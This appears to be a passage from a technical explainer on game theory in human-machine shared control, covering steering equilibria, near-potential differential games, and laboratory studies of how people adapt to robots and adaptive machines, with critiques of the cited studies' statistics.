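If each party responds to the current deviations, its equilibrium strategy has the form uᵢ = −Kᵢx, where the *gain* Kᵢ sets how strongly it corrects. The gain is Kᵢ = Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢ, and the matrices P₁ and P₂ solve two *coupled Riccati equations*:

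AᵀPᵢ + PᵢA + Qᵢ − PᵢSᵢPᵢ − PᵢSⱼPⱼ − PⱼSⱼPᵢ = 0,

where j is the other party and Sᵢ = BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢᵀ. Without the last two terms, this is the standard equation for a single controller. With them, it is the equation for controlling a car that the other party is already steering. P₂ appears in the driver's equation and P₁ in the controller's, so an engineer has to solve the two together. From a starting deviation x₀, party i's objective in equilibrium is x₀ᵀPᵢx₀.

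### How each leaves work to the other

Suppose only the sideways error matters, so that x is a single number, which starts at 1. The two inputs add up, so dx/dt = u₁ + u₂. Each party's objective is the integral of x² plus the square of its own input. The joint cost counts the error once and both efforts:

J = ∫ (x² + u₁² + u₂²) dt.

If both parties use the same gain k, the error shrinks as e^(−2kt) and J = (1 + 2k²)/(4k). J is lowest at k = 1/√2, or 0.707, where it also equals 0.707.

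For the feedback equilibrium, A is 0 and the other given matrices are 1, so the driver's Riccati equation becomes 1 − p₁² − 2p₁p₂ = 0. The controller's equation is the same with p₁ and p₂ swapped. The solution is p₁ = p₂ = 1/√3, so each gain is 0.577. The joint cost is then 0.722, about 2 per cent above the team optimum.

The driver and the controller both correct less than at the team optimum because each can improve its own objective by leaving more of the work to the other. If the driver cuts her gain by a tenth from the team optimum, to 0.636, the error lasts slightly longer and the controller, which responds to the error, does a larger share of the correcting. The driver's objective improves from 0.530 to 0.523, while the controller's worsens from 0.530 to 0.558. Her best reply to a controller gain of 0.707 is lower still, at 0.518. The same reasoning applies to the controller, and the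 two settle at gains of 0.577 each. Both objectives are then also 0.577, which is worse for both than the 0.530 at the team optimum.

| How they steer | Driver's gain | Controller's gain | Driver's objective | Controller's objective | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.707 |
| Only the driver cuts her gain | 0.518 | 0.707 | 0.518 | 0.612 | 0.722 |
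| Feedback equilibrium | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.722 |
| Each steers as if alone | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Driver commits to a gain first | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The loss is much larger if the driver can commit to a gain before the controller responds. She then does best to take her hands off the wheel, because the controller's best reply is to do all the steering. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* compares Nash and leader-follower strategies as models of how drivers respond to automated steering.

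If the driver and the controller each steer as if alone, they overcorrect and the joint cost rises to 0.75, yet each party's own objective falls to 0.5, below its value at the team optimum. Both objectives include the error, so their sum counts it twice, and that sum is lowest when both gains are 1. When both parties dislike the same error, the designer has to decide whether to count it once or twice. For one car that has drifted off its path, counting it once is more natural.

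### Committing to a time path

So far, both parties have responded to the error as it changes, which is called *feedback* play. In *open-loop* play, each party chooses its inputs for the whole period at the start and keeps to them whatever happens to the car.

In the example, this change is enough to make the equilibrium the team optimum. The driver's objective is

J₁ = J − ∫ u₂² dt.

In open-loop play, u₂ is a fixed path that the driver cannot alter, so the last term is a constant for her. The path that minimises J₁ therefore also minimises J, given the controller's path. The same holds for the controller, so an equilibrium is a point where neither can lower J alone. Because J is a strictly convex function of the two paths, such a point is the team optimum, as with the heights of the two ends of the table. Each party's input has size 0.707e^(−1.414t), the same as under the team gain.

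In feedback play, the controller applies u₂ = −k₂x, so the driver can affect its effort by changing x. If she steers less, that effort rises, but her objective does not include it.

If a driver tried the same thing in open-loop play, reducing her input by a tenth throughout, the controller would keep to its planned inputs without compensating, and 5 per cent of the original error would remain permanently. In feedback play, cutting her gain by a tenth reduces her share of the steering from 50 to 47 per cent, and the error still shrinks to zero.

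The argument still holds if the driver and the controller count effort differently. In this example they can also weigh the error differently, because multiplying a party's whole objective by a constant doesn't affect its choices. With several deviations, however, the argument requires Q₁ to be a multiple of Q₂. If the driver cares mostly about sideways distance and the controller mostly about heading, J₁ differs from any such joint cost by a term that the driver can influence. The same problem arises at the pothole, where the two have different target lines.

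An open-loop plan also cannot correct for a gust of wind, because it contains no response to unexpected errors. The driver and controller can reach the team optimum as an equilibrium only by giving up the ability to react or by committing to the team gain.

### One function for two players

The joint cost in the open-loop example is a *potential function*, which makes the game a potential game. If either party alone changes its action in a way that improves its own objective, the joint cost also falls.

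The drivers of the haulage company's two vans were playing a potential game, although they had no common objective. The potential is 6 when one van takes each road and 5.5 when both take the fast road. The drop of 0.5 equals the half hour that the second driver saves by switching. Minimising the potential correctly predicts that both vans will take the fast road, although the fleet as a whole loses time. A potential function predicts what the players will do, which may not be best for them as a team.

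For differential games, Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, state the condition in terms of *Hamiltonians*. A Hamiltonian adds the cost at this instant to the effect of the current change in x on later costs. In the scalar example, with a factor of ½ that makes the derivatives simpler, the driver's is

H₁ = ½(x² + u₁²) + λ₁(u₁ + u₂).

The number λ₁ is the price of error to the driver, meaning how much a little more error now would add to her later costs. A single planner with potential function J_p has a Hamiltonian H_p with a price λ_p. The game is an *exact potential differential game* if

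∂H_p/∂uᵢ = ∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ

for every party i. Each party then faces the same trade-off as the planner when it considers a small change in its own input.

For J to be a potential, the driver's condition must satisfy u₁ + λ_p = u₁ + λ₁, so the costates λ_p and λ₁, which measure the marginal cost of error, must be equal. In open-loop play, both are 0.707x. In feedback play, λ₁ is only 0.577x because the controller will remove part of the error, so J is no longer a potential.

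In the feedback equilibrium, the driver and the controller steer exactly like a single planner who gives the squared error two-thirds of its real weight. Such a planner would minimise ∫ (⅔x² + u₁² + u₂²) dt and would also choose both gains to be 0.577. An engineer who observed only the steering could therefore describe it perfectly as a single optimisation and still not notice that both parties would prefer the team optimum.

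### Games that nearly have a potential

Exact potential games are rare in practice. Varga and colleagues note that the published examples have some special structure, such as each input affecting only one state variable. Turning a steering wheel, however, changes both a car's heading and its position.

They therefore relax the condition. The *differential distance* between a game and an exact potential game is the size of the difference between ∂H_p/∂uᵢ and ∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ. If it stays below a small number Δ for every party, the game is a *near-potential differential game*. Both derivatives are zero along the optimal paths, so the proofs use small departures from those paths. The relevant quantity there is the gap between BᵢᵀP_p and BᵢᵀPᵢ, where P_p is the planner's Riccati matrix. In the scalar feedback game, this gap is 0.13 if the planner minimises J, and zero if the planner weights the error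 at two-thirds.

To find the planner's objective, the method estimates both parties' gains from recorded movements, then searches for one set of weights that would make those gains optimal. In a simulation where the signal had only about three times the power of the measurement noise, the planner's trajectory differed from the game's by at most 0.076. When the signal had a thousand times the power of the noise, the largest difference was 0.012.

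Varga (2024), in *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games*, proves a limit on how far apart the two trajectories can be. If x\* is the path of the game and x_p the planner's, then

‖x_p(t) − x\*(t)‖ ≤ C(t) × Δ.

At any time t, the limit is proportional to the distance between the games, so it halves if the planner's objective fits twice as closely. But C(t) contains the factor t × e^(ct), where c depends on how fast the two systems respond, so the limit grows quickly with time even if the car returns to its path.

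This bound can be loose, as the scalar example shows. With J as the planner's objective, the error shrinks as e^(−1.414t), compared with e^(−1.155t) in the feedback equilibrium. The two paths differ most after 0.78 seconds, by 0.074. The inequality at the start of Varga's proof allows a difference of 0.61 at that moment and more than 1,500 after five seconds, when the real difference is 0.002. Varga suggests applying the result to short intervals in turn, with a smaller distance in each. The result is therefore useful for showing that similar games lead to similar movements, but it gives little idea of how large the difference is over a whole journey.

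### A vehicle with an arm

Varga and colleagues developed near-potential games for vehicles that maintain roadsides. An operator moves a long hydraulic arm with a joystick while the automation steers the vehicle. Steering also moves the arm, so the automation can help her, but no sensor on the vehicle measures how far the arm is from where she wants it.

The first design assumes that the controller has this information, as it might in a simulator or a test area. An engineer writes a *global objective* for the whole machine and chooses the controller's weights so that the resulting equilibrium minimises it. In the scalar example, with J as the global objective, the best gain for the controller is 0.640. The driver responds with a gain of 0.547, and the joint cost falls from 0.722 to 0.720. It does not reach 0.707 because the driver steers less when the controller steers more.

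They then fit a near-potential game to the behaviour of the operator and this controller, and use it to estimate the missing measurements from the two inputs. For example, if an operator always corrects with a gain of 0.577, a joystick input of 0.3 implies an error of 0.52. The full estimate also includes the vehicle's steering, which also moves the arm. Finally, they tune a second controller, which uses this estimate, to steer as much like the first one as possible.

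As in Witsenhausen's example, the operator's actions carry information. The design assumes that she moves the joystick only to correct the arm. If she learned that larger movements brought more help from the steering, she might exaggerate them, and the estimate would be wrong.

Sixteen people each tried the three controllers on a simulator, in random order and without being told which was which. None was a professional operator or had used the simulator before. After about four minutes of practice, they used a joystick to guide the arm along a red line while the vehicle moved at 1.2 metres a second.

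| Controller | Average error of the arm | Rating for helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the vehicle and ignores the arm | 0.502 m | 3.50 |
| Cooperates, with full information | 0.327 m | 7.81 |
| Cooperates, with limited information | 0.349 m | 7.00 |

The error for each run is the root mean square of the arm's distance from the line. The limited-information controller reduced this error by 30 per cent compared with the controller that ignored the arm. The p-value for this difference was 0.0071, below the threshold of 0.01 that Varga and colleagues had set to allow for a second test on the same data. Every participant could tell the uncooperative controller from the other two.

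The limited-information controller, which used no sensor on the arm, achieved on average 87 per cent of the improvement possible with full information. The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from the near-potential design, because no participant used a hand-tuned limited-information controller.

### Are the two cooperative controllers equivalent?

Varga and colleagues also conclude that the two cooperative controllers perform equally well. They use *two one-sided tests*, a standard method for showing that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 5 centimetres, and tests whether the data rule out that the new controller is worse by more than that, and separately whether they rule out that it is better by more than that. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

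The reported p-values are 0.15 and 0.43, so neither test succeeds. Varga and colleagues accept equivalence because they take a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that the means do not differ, but this method requires a p-value below 0.05 to show equivalence. Under their reading, a very small or noisy experiment could most easily show that two controllers were the same. They also do not state their margin, and without one a claim of equivalence has no definite meaning.

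The questionnaire results have the same problem. For each of the three questions, one of the two p-values is below 0.05 but the other is between 0.22 and 0.36.

In a paired test with 16 people, a difference of 15.3 centimetres and a p-value of 0.0071 imply a standard error of about 5 centimetres. If the comparison between the two cooperative controllers was about as precise, its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 centimetres in favour of limited information to 11 centimetres against it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that cooperative steering helps, but the true loss from the missing sensor could be zero, or it could be more than half of the 17.5 centimetres that full cooperation gained.

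### Finding out what the driver minimises

The coupled Riccati equations require the driver's objective as well as the controller's. In the 16-person test, Varga and colleagues set the operator's weights in advance and used the same weights for every participant. They suggest that this may explain some of the remaining differences between the two cooperative controllers, and that future studies should identify each operator's weights.

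In *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, Varga (2024) tries to do this while the machine is in use. The best objective for the automation depends on the human's objective, but the human also adapts to the automation, so the controller keeps repeating three steps.

1. It estimates both parties' gains from the measured deviations and inputs, giving more weight to recent data.
2. It searches for the weights that come closest to satisfying the Riccati equations with those gains.
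3. It recalculates its own weights to suit the global objective.

The scalar example shows why the second step has to include the controller. Suppose the controller's gain is 0.7 and the driver's is 0.4. If her weight on effort is 1, her Riccati equation gives her weight on error as 0.4² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. An engineer who assumed she steered alone would calculate 0.4² = 0.16 and conclude that she hardly cared about the error, when she corrects little because the controller already makes most of the correction.

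The answer also depends on the pair being in a feedback equilibrium. If both used the team gain of 0.707, the same formula would give a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. Whether people play equilibria is an empirical question, but in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, Na and Cole (2022) found that a Nash model fitted three of six drivers better than a conventional model did, and the other three equally well.

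Varga simulated an operator who becomes tired or has to work in fog. Halfway through a two-minute run, her weight on the arm's error dropped from 50 to 0.5, and her gain on that error fell from 3.16 to 0.72. The adaptive controller, which updates its weights every second, then steered more strongly to compensate. After the change, the arm's error with adaptation was about one-eleventh of the error without it. Both errors were very small, at 0.00002 and 0.0002, so the simulation gives little evidence of how much adaptation would help on a rough road.

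Varga also ran the controller with a person at the joystick. It worked in real time, updating 25 times a second, and the plotted paths show closer tracking with adaptation. He gives no statistics for this trial and leaves a study with many participants to future work.

### Steering within limits

A steering system can turn only so far, and a car must stay on the road. The Riccati equations cannot include such hard limits, but *model predictive control* can. The controller plans a short time ahead within the limits, applies only the first step of the plan, and then plans again from the new position. *Kooperative Regelungskonzepte auf Basis der Spieltheorie und deren Anwendung auf Fahrerassistenzsysteme* takes a similar approach to driver assistance. It solves a differential game over a sliding time window for two systems, one that controls speed and one that controls steering.

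Each plan in this method is usually open-loop, but repeated planning makes the control respond to the current error. In the scalar example, both parties use the team gain of 0.707 when they plan far ahead. This is not a feedback equilibrium, because a driver facing a controller with that gain would do best to cut her own gain to 0.518. The method would therefore predict the wrong gains for a pair in feedback equilibrium, where both gains are 0.577.

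A shorter horizon can correct this. If each plan covers T seconds and ignores any error that remains afterwards, the gain is tanh(1.414T)/1.414, which equals 0.577 when T is about 0.81 seconds. Shortening the horizon lowers the gain because the plan counts less of the future benefit of correcting the error now. At this horizon, the reduction exactly offsets the effect of not expecting the other party to respond.

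A vehicle with several deviations has many gains, and one horizon cannot match them all. In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for each party on the deviations that remain at the end of the plan. A program then adjusts the penalties and the horizon together to bring the resulting gains as close as possible to solving the coupled Riccati equations.

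In an example with two state variables, this reduced the largest difference from the feedback equilibrium's path to 0.01, from 0.14 with an earlier method that adjusts only the horizon. In an example with four state variables, the largest difference fell from 0.051 to 0.027. Varga and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the difference. Unlike the limit for near-potential games, this limit shrinks as the vehicle settles. For the scalar example with long-range planning, it equals the actual difference at every moment. For their own example with four state variables, it is 0.371, about 14 times the largest difference in the simulation.

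The limit applies only when there are no constraints. In the one example with constraints, a simulated oscillator stayed within its position and speed bounds, while the unconstrained strategy broke them. The paper does not compare the result with the true equilibrium under those constraints. Minimising the mismatch in the Riccati equations doesn't guarantee that the combined system is stable, so an engineer has to check stability separately.

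The method takes both parties' objectives as given, and all its examples are numerical. To use it with a real driver, an engineer would first have to estimate the driver's objective from the driver's steering. The adaptive controller's estimation procedure relies on the unconstrained Riccati equations, so when a driver has reached the steering limit, the estimate could wrongly imply that the driver does not want to turn any further.

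## Laboratory tests of how people behave with a partner that adapts

The steering models assume that a driver responds as well as she can to the controller, but Na and Cole tested this on only six drivers. Experimenters can test the assumption more directly with simpler tasks. They give each participant a cost to keep low, such as the force on a handle or the height of a bar on a screen. Because they chose the cost, they can calculate the equilibria in advance and compare them with what people do.

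### Two people, or one person with two hands

*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the *prisoner's dilemma* into a movement task. In the original puzzle, two prisoners each choose whether to protect or accuse the other. If both protect, each serves three years, and if both accuse, each serves seven. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves ten.

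In the movement version, two people sat side by side, and each pushed a robotic handle forward to reach a bar 15 centimetres wide. A simulated spring resisted each push. One end of each bar stood for protecting and the other for accusing, and the stiffness of both springs depended on where the two players touched their bars. Braun and colleagues used the prison sentences as stiffnesses for the four corner cases and interpolated between them. Let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 at the protecting end to 1 at the accusing end. Player 1's stiffness is then

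3 − 3x₁ + 7x₂,

and player 2's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. By moving to the accusing end, a player takes 3 units off their own spring and adds 7 to their partner's. Two players who each minimise their own effort therefore both end up there, with 7 units each. A single decision maker who feels both springs minimises the sum, 6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂, and chooses the protecting ends, with 3 units each.

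Eight pairs played this game, and eight other people played it alone with a handle in each hand. Each session had 20 sets of 40 movements, and before each set the experimenters chose at random which end was which. The participants didn't know the rule and were told only to complete the task as easily as possible. At the start of a set, each of the four combinations occurred about a quarter of the time. By the end, all eight pairs tended strongly towards the Nash equilibrium, and all eight individuals preferred the cooperative solution. The two groups differed significantly in how often they reached each outcome (p < 0.01).

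In a second game, the two hand movements added up to move a virtual mass to a target on the diagonal. Each player saw only one of the mass's two coordinates and had to bring that one to its target. If both players pull diagonally, they help each other. If each pulls only along the axis they can see, which is the Nash equilibrium, each moves 1.4 times as far and does twice as much work against the spring. On average, pairs pulled mostly along their own axes and individuals pulled diagonally, although both varied widely.

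However, the two groups differed in what they felt and knew as well as in their objectives. A person with both handles felt both springs, while each member of a pair felt only one and did not know that their choice affected the other's. Pair members may have been unwilling to help each other or unaware that they could. Braun and colleagues note that people cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where players know the payoffs. They suggest showing each player the partner's force to test whether this increases cooperation.

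Players can also reach the equilibrium in the first game by trial and error, without thinking about the partner, because the accusing end saves 3 units wherever the partner goes. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, compared several learning models with people's behaviour in games of this kind and favoured *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, with an added cost for departing from one's average behaviour.

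### What each partner can see

*Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* (Chackochan and Sanguineti, 2019) used a task in which players do worse if they ignore their partner. A simulated spring joined the hands of two people who could not see each other. Both moved from the same start to the same target, but each had to pass through a different point on the way and saw only their own. They earned up to 100 points for passing close to their own point and keeping the force in the spring low. An average gap of 2 centimetres between their hands counted as much as missing the point by 1 centimetre.

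Of the 15 pairs, five only felt the spring, five also saw an arrow showing its force, and five saw the partner's cursor. The arrow and cursor gave information about the partner's movements, but nobody learned the partner's goal directly. When the experimenters asked afterwards what the partner had been doing, participants gave no consistent answer.

In the Nash equilibrium, both hands pass each point at about the same time, with little force between them. If each player plans as if alone, the two take turns leading, each pulling the other along when approaching their own point. After ten blocks of 12 movements, the pairs who saw the partner's cursor were closest to the equilibrium, while those who only felt the spring moved more like people planning alone. This difference between the groups was significant at only one of the two points, and each group had only five pairs.

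Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium here is a good way to collaborate. Chackochan and Sanguineti reproduce the learning with *fictitious play*, in which each player predicts the partner's next movement from earlier ones and plans the best reply. The player needs to estimate the partner's actions but not their goal. *Computational joint action* develops a similar model for players who know only their own goals and choose between several strategies.

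### A game against a hidden machine

In these experiments both partners were people, so the experimenters could not control how the partner learned. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) replaced one partner with a machine and varied its learning rule in three online experiments with 20 people each. Their paper, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

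The participant chose a number h between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse or finger from side to side. The machine chose a number m, which the participant never saw. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

Chasnov and colleagues chose these formulas so that the possible outcomes would be far enough apart to tell which one people had reached. The costs in the table follow from the formulas.

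| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Equilibrium led by the human | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Lowest sum of the two costs | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.040 | 0.021 |

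The fourth row is the *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, in which each party correctly predicts how the other will respond to a change and does the best it can given that prediction.

### How fast the machine adapts

In the first experiment, the machine used *gradient descent*, taking repeated steps in the direction that lowers its own cost:

new m = m − α(m − h).

At each step, the machine closes a share α of the gap between m and h. At the fastest setting, α = 1, it copies the person. At the slowest, α = 0, it does not adapt, and Chasnov and colleagues fixed m at its Nash value of −0.2. Each participant played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates.

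When the machine copies the person, her cost is 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, the equilibrium led by the human. When the machine instead holds m at −0.2, her cost is lowest at h = −0.2, and moving to h = 0.2 would raise it from 0.144 to 0.224.

Most participants behaved as predicted. At α = 0, their median actions differed significantly from the human-led equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1, they differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the human-led equilibrium. The result at α = 0 is limited evidence about adaptation, because it shows only that people can find the best reply to a constant action.

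The speed matters because people find the best position by moving and watching the bar. If the machine updates 60 times a second, the rate at which the experiment recorded data, it takes about four seconds to close half the gap at α = 0.003 and a thirtieth of a second at α = 0.3. At the slower speed, the person sees the effect of her own movement and may move again before the machine has caught up. At the faster speed, the bar already reflects the machine's response, so she takes it into account without knowing that there is a follower. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who used gradient descent, treating m as fixed at each step, would end at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine adapted.

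Isa (2024) found the same pattern in simulations with 64 inputs for the simulated human and 128 for the machine. The simulated human estimated the slope of its cost by trying several points, much as a person tries several mouse positions. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also studies the adaptation rate, as well as how the screen displays the cost. Both follow-ups come from the same research group, so neither is an independent replication.

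### When the machine adapts its rule

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it. It followed the rule m = Lh plus a constant, and changed only the constant between two 20-second trials. The change in h divided by the change in m gave the slope of the person's response. The machine then calculated the best L for that slope and repeated the process ten times.

The machine began by copying the human, with L = 1. Against this rule, she should lower h by 0.2 for each unit that m rises, and the machine's best reply is to raise L to 1.17. Her slope then changes from −0.2 to −0.35, and the machine raises L to 1.26. The two converge at a slope of −0.54 and an L of 1.35, where neither needs to revise its expectation of the other.

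Over the ten rounds, the rules moved significantly towards these values. The actions also shifted in the predicted direction, but not significantly. At the predicted end point, the machine's cost is 0.043, compared with 0.020 when it only copied the person. Estimating the person's response raised the machine's cost because each new rule changed the response the machine had just measured.

In the third experiment, the machine followed the rule m = Lh in two trials with slightly different values of L, compared its own costs, and moved L toward the value that gave the lower cost. It needed no estimate of the person's response. In theory, L settles at 5/11. The person's cost is then about 0.096 + 0.40h², so the bar rises whichever way she moves from h = 0. She stays there, which keeps m at 0 too, the machine's optimum. Her cost would be lower at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, but she cannot reach that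 point while the machine follows this rule.

By the last round, the actions had shifted significantly towards the machine's optimum, and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum. The values of L still differed significantly from 5/11. Compared with the human-led equilibrium, the machine did better and the person did worse, with her predicted cost rising from 0.080 to 0.096. This is still well below 0.144, her cost at the Nash equilibrium.

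None of the three learning rules leads to the lowest sum of the two costs, and the experiments did not test whether people would try to reach it, even at a higher cost to themselves. Chasnov and colleagues deliberately gave the two parties different aims, told participants to keep their own bar small, and hid what the machine was doing, so a participant who wanted to help the machine could not have known how. The results show that people respond close to optimally to a machine's rule in a simple task, which is what a designer needs to predict an equilibrium.

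Some of the evidence for agreement with theory also comes from tests that found no significant difference, and a test with 20 people can miss a moderate difference. The 16-person vehicle test had the same problem.

### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

A machine can also use its rule to find the outcome that is best for the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, study a cost that both parties want low but only the human knows. The machine sees only the two actions. In their main test, the cost is

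c = ½h² + ½m²,

where h and m measure the distance from the best pair of actions, and the machine has to find that pair.

Each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds m at its current estimate. The person moves to her best h, which becomes the machine's new estimate of her optimal action. In the other trial, m changes one for one with her movement, and the machine adopts the value m has when she stops.

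Suppose the machine already has the right estimate of h, but its m is 0.65 too high. In the second kind of trial, m = 0.65 + h. The person can lower m by moving h below zero, but that also adds to the cost. Her best compromise is h = −0.325, which leaves m at 0.325. The error therefore halves every round and falls to 0.0006 after ten.

Isa and colleagues tested this version, in which the person and the machine each choose one action, on 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points. They then recruited 20 people for each of three versions in which the person, the machine or both chose two actions. In all four versions, the machine's estimates converged towards the optimum over ten rounds, and in the first the results closely matched the simulations. The simulated human minimises the cost in each trial, so the method does not rely on the human teaching the machine. The kitchen robot, by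 contrast, succeeded much less often when its user cooked as if alone.

A person who knew how the machine learned could still gain by teaching it. In the example, she could move further than would minimise the current cost, and so cut the error in each round to 27 per cent of its previous value instead of 50. Her cost on the second trial would be higher, but her total over a long session would be about 13 per cent lower. Participants had only been told to keep a circle on the screen small, and they showed no sign of such planning.

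The speed of learning depends on a cost function that the machine does not know. If the person's own movement counted nine times as heavily in that function, the error would shrink by a tenth in each round, and about a third would remain after ten rounds. Isa and colleagues report that pilot experiments with other quadratic costs also converged, but they leave the general conditions for convergence to future work. They also removed participants who failed an attention check five times. The check required finding the lowest cost, so the results exclude people who could not do so.

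The main limitation, as Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters supplied the cost. Isa and colleagues hope to use the method for exoskeletons, where the human cost might be the energy spent on walking. A wearer would not see this cost as a circle on a screen, and may respond to it less precisely.

### An exoskeleton that shares the effort

*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) tested a real wrist exoskeleton. Participants bent the wrist up and down to follow a moving target while the device carried a 1-kilogram load. Low tracking error was a shared goal, as with the driver and the lane-keeping system. The controller modelled the person as minimising the error plus her own effort. The robot's objective was the error plus its own effort, weighted by 1 − λ, and hers, weighted by λ, so a higher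 λ meant more help.

The robot kept estimating how much weight the person gave to the error, by finding the value that best explained their recent movements as part of a Nash equilibrium. In a first test, ten people alternated between following the target and staying passive. The estimate levelled off after about 15 seconds of active tracking and dropped quickly when they stopped.

Twenty other people then used the device with λ = 0.5 and no instruction about how hard to work. Their muscles were less active and they tracked the target better than without assistance. They did not leave all the work to the robot, even though people usually reduce effort with practice. Differences between people accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the estimated weights, and differences between trials by the same person accounted for the rest, so each person had a fairly stable way of sharing the task.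 The person's force and the robot's also matched better as the trials went on.

A person may need this practice to learn what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models this learning as a change in the person's expectations. With this model, the robot can decide when it is worth taking an action to show the person what it can do.

In their last experiment, Hafs and colleagues tested the same 20 people at four values of λ between 0 and 1. As λ rose, the people applied less force and the robot applied more, while the position error did not clearly change. At λ = 1, individual differences largely disappeared, and people became more passive.

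Hafs and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that people control their movements in a way that resembles game theory. The results clearly show that people adapt to the robot's objective, but they fit less well with an equilibrium in which each person's objective is fixed. The estimated weight on error also fell as λ rose, which it should not have done under that model. In the earlier steering example, suppose the controller gives a weight of one half to both its own effort and the driver's. Its equilibrium gain rises from 0.577 to 1.134, and the driver's falls to 0.378. Putting these gains into the driver's Riccati equation still gives a weight on error of 0.378² + 2 × 1.134 × 0.378 = 1, the same as before. A falling estimate means either that the robot's help changed what people were trying to achieve, or that they reduced their effort by more than the equilibrium predicts.

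The model's predictions of the person's force were also off by about 0.3 newton metres, mostly because they were too low. Hafs and colleagues suggest this is because the model leaves out the random errors in human movement.

### People who choose the safer option

In all these tasks, the screen or the handle showed the cost in real time. When outcomes are uncertain, people may not choose the action with the lowest expected cost, and a machine that assumes they do will predict their choices wrongly. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models of how people choose under risk.

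The *noisily rational* model uses the formula for human error from the cooking task, so a person is always most likely to choose the action with the highest expected reward. The alternative, cumulative prospect theory, can give rare events extra weight and also transforms the rewards. It counts a gain R as R^a, with a between 0 and 1, so each additional point matters less.

In the first study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. Accelerating would get them a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping would make them return a rental car late and pay a fine. Most chose to stop, whether the chance of a red light was 95 per cent or 5 per cent. At 95 per cent, stopping was the better choice on average, and the two models predicted equally well. Prospect theory predicted significantly better at 5 per cent, when stopping was the worse choice. When the expected rewards were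 far apart, people chose the better action 93 per cent of the time, so the choice of model matters mainly when the options are close.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but fell 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Of 50 people who answered online, 84 per cent chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model can never give the option with the lower average, here the stable tower, more than a 50 per cent chance, so its best fit gave each tower a 50 per cent chance. Prospect theory matched the observed proportions almost exactly.

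A simpler model could also explain this choice. The unstable tower's score has a variance of 1,764, so someone who scores options as the taxi passenger does would prefer the stable tower with any θ above about 0.0006. With the typical parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, prospect theory would favour the unstable tower, because it treats a 20 per cent chance as about 26 per cent and values the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0. The theory fits the cup data because Kwon and colleagues estimated its parameters from people's choices in the task.

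Kwon and colleagues provide stronger evidence for prospect theory in a maze game with 17 players. In one choice, 12 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. In another, 15 accepted about 0.9 points to avoid a path worth 1.1 on average, which usually gave 1.6 but had a 5 per cent chance of losing 8.4. A single positive θ cannot explain why people took the first gamble, but a tendency to overweight rare events explains both choices. When the researchers fitted each player's parameters on one maze and tested them on another, prospect theory again predicted better.

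In a test of what a robot gains from the better model, ten people built towers with a real robot arm. Three-quarters of the towers were stable. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable tower, so the robot using it often reached for the same cup as the person and had to replan its movement. With the prospect-theory model, the robot reached for a cup that helped. The pair finished significantly sooner, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and participants rated the work as more efficient. Their preference for this robot fell just short of significance (p < 0.07).

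Each person built only one recorded tower with each robot, after ten practice trials, and six of the ten participants had used the robot before. The robot was also given the points and the probability of a collapse. If it had to learn these too, it could misclassify a person as cautious when that person actually knew the odds better.
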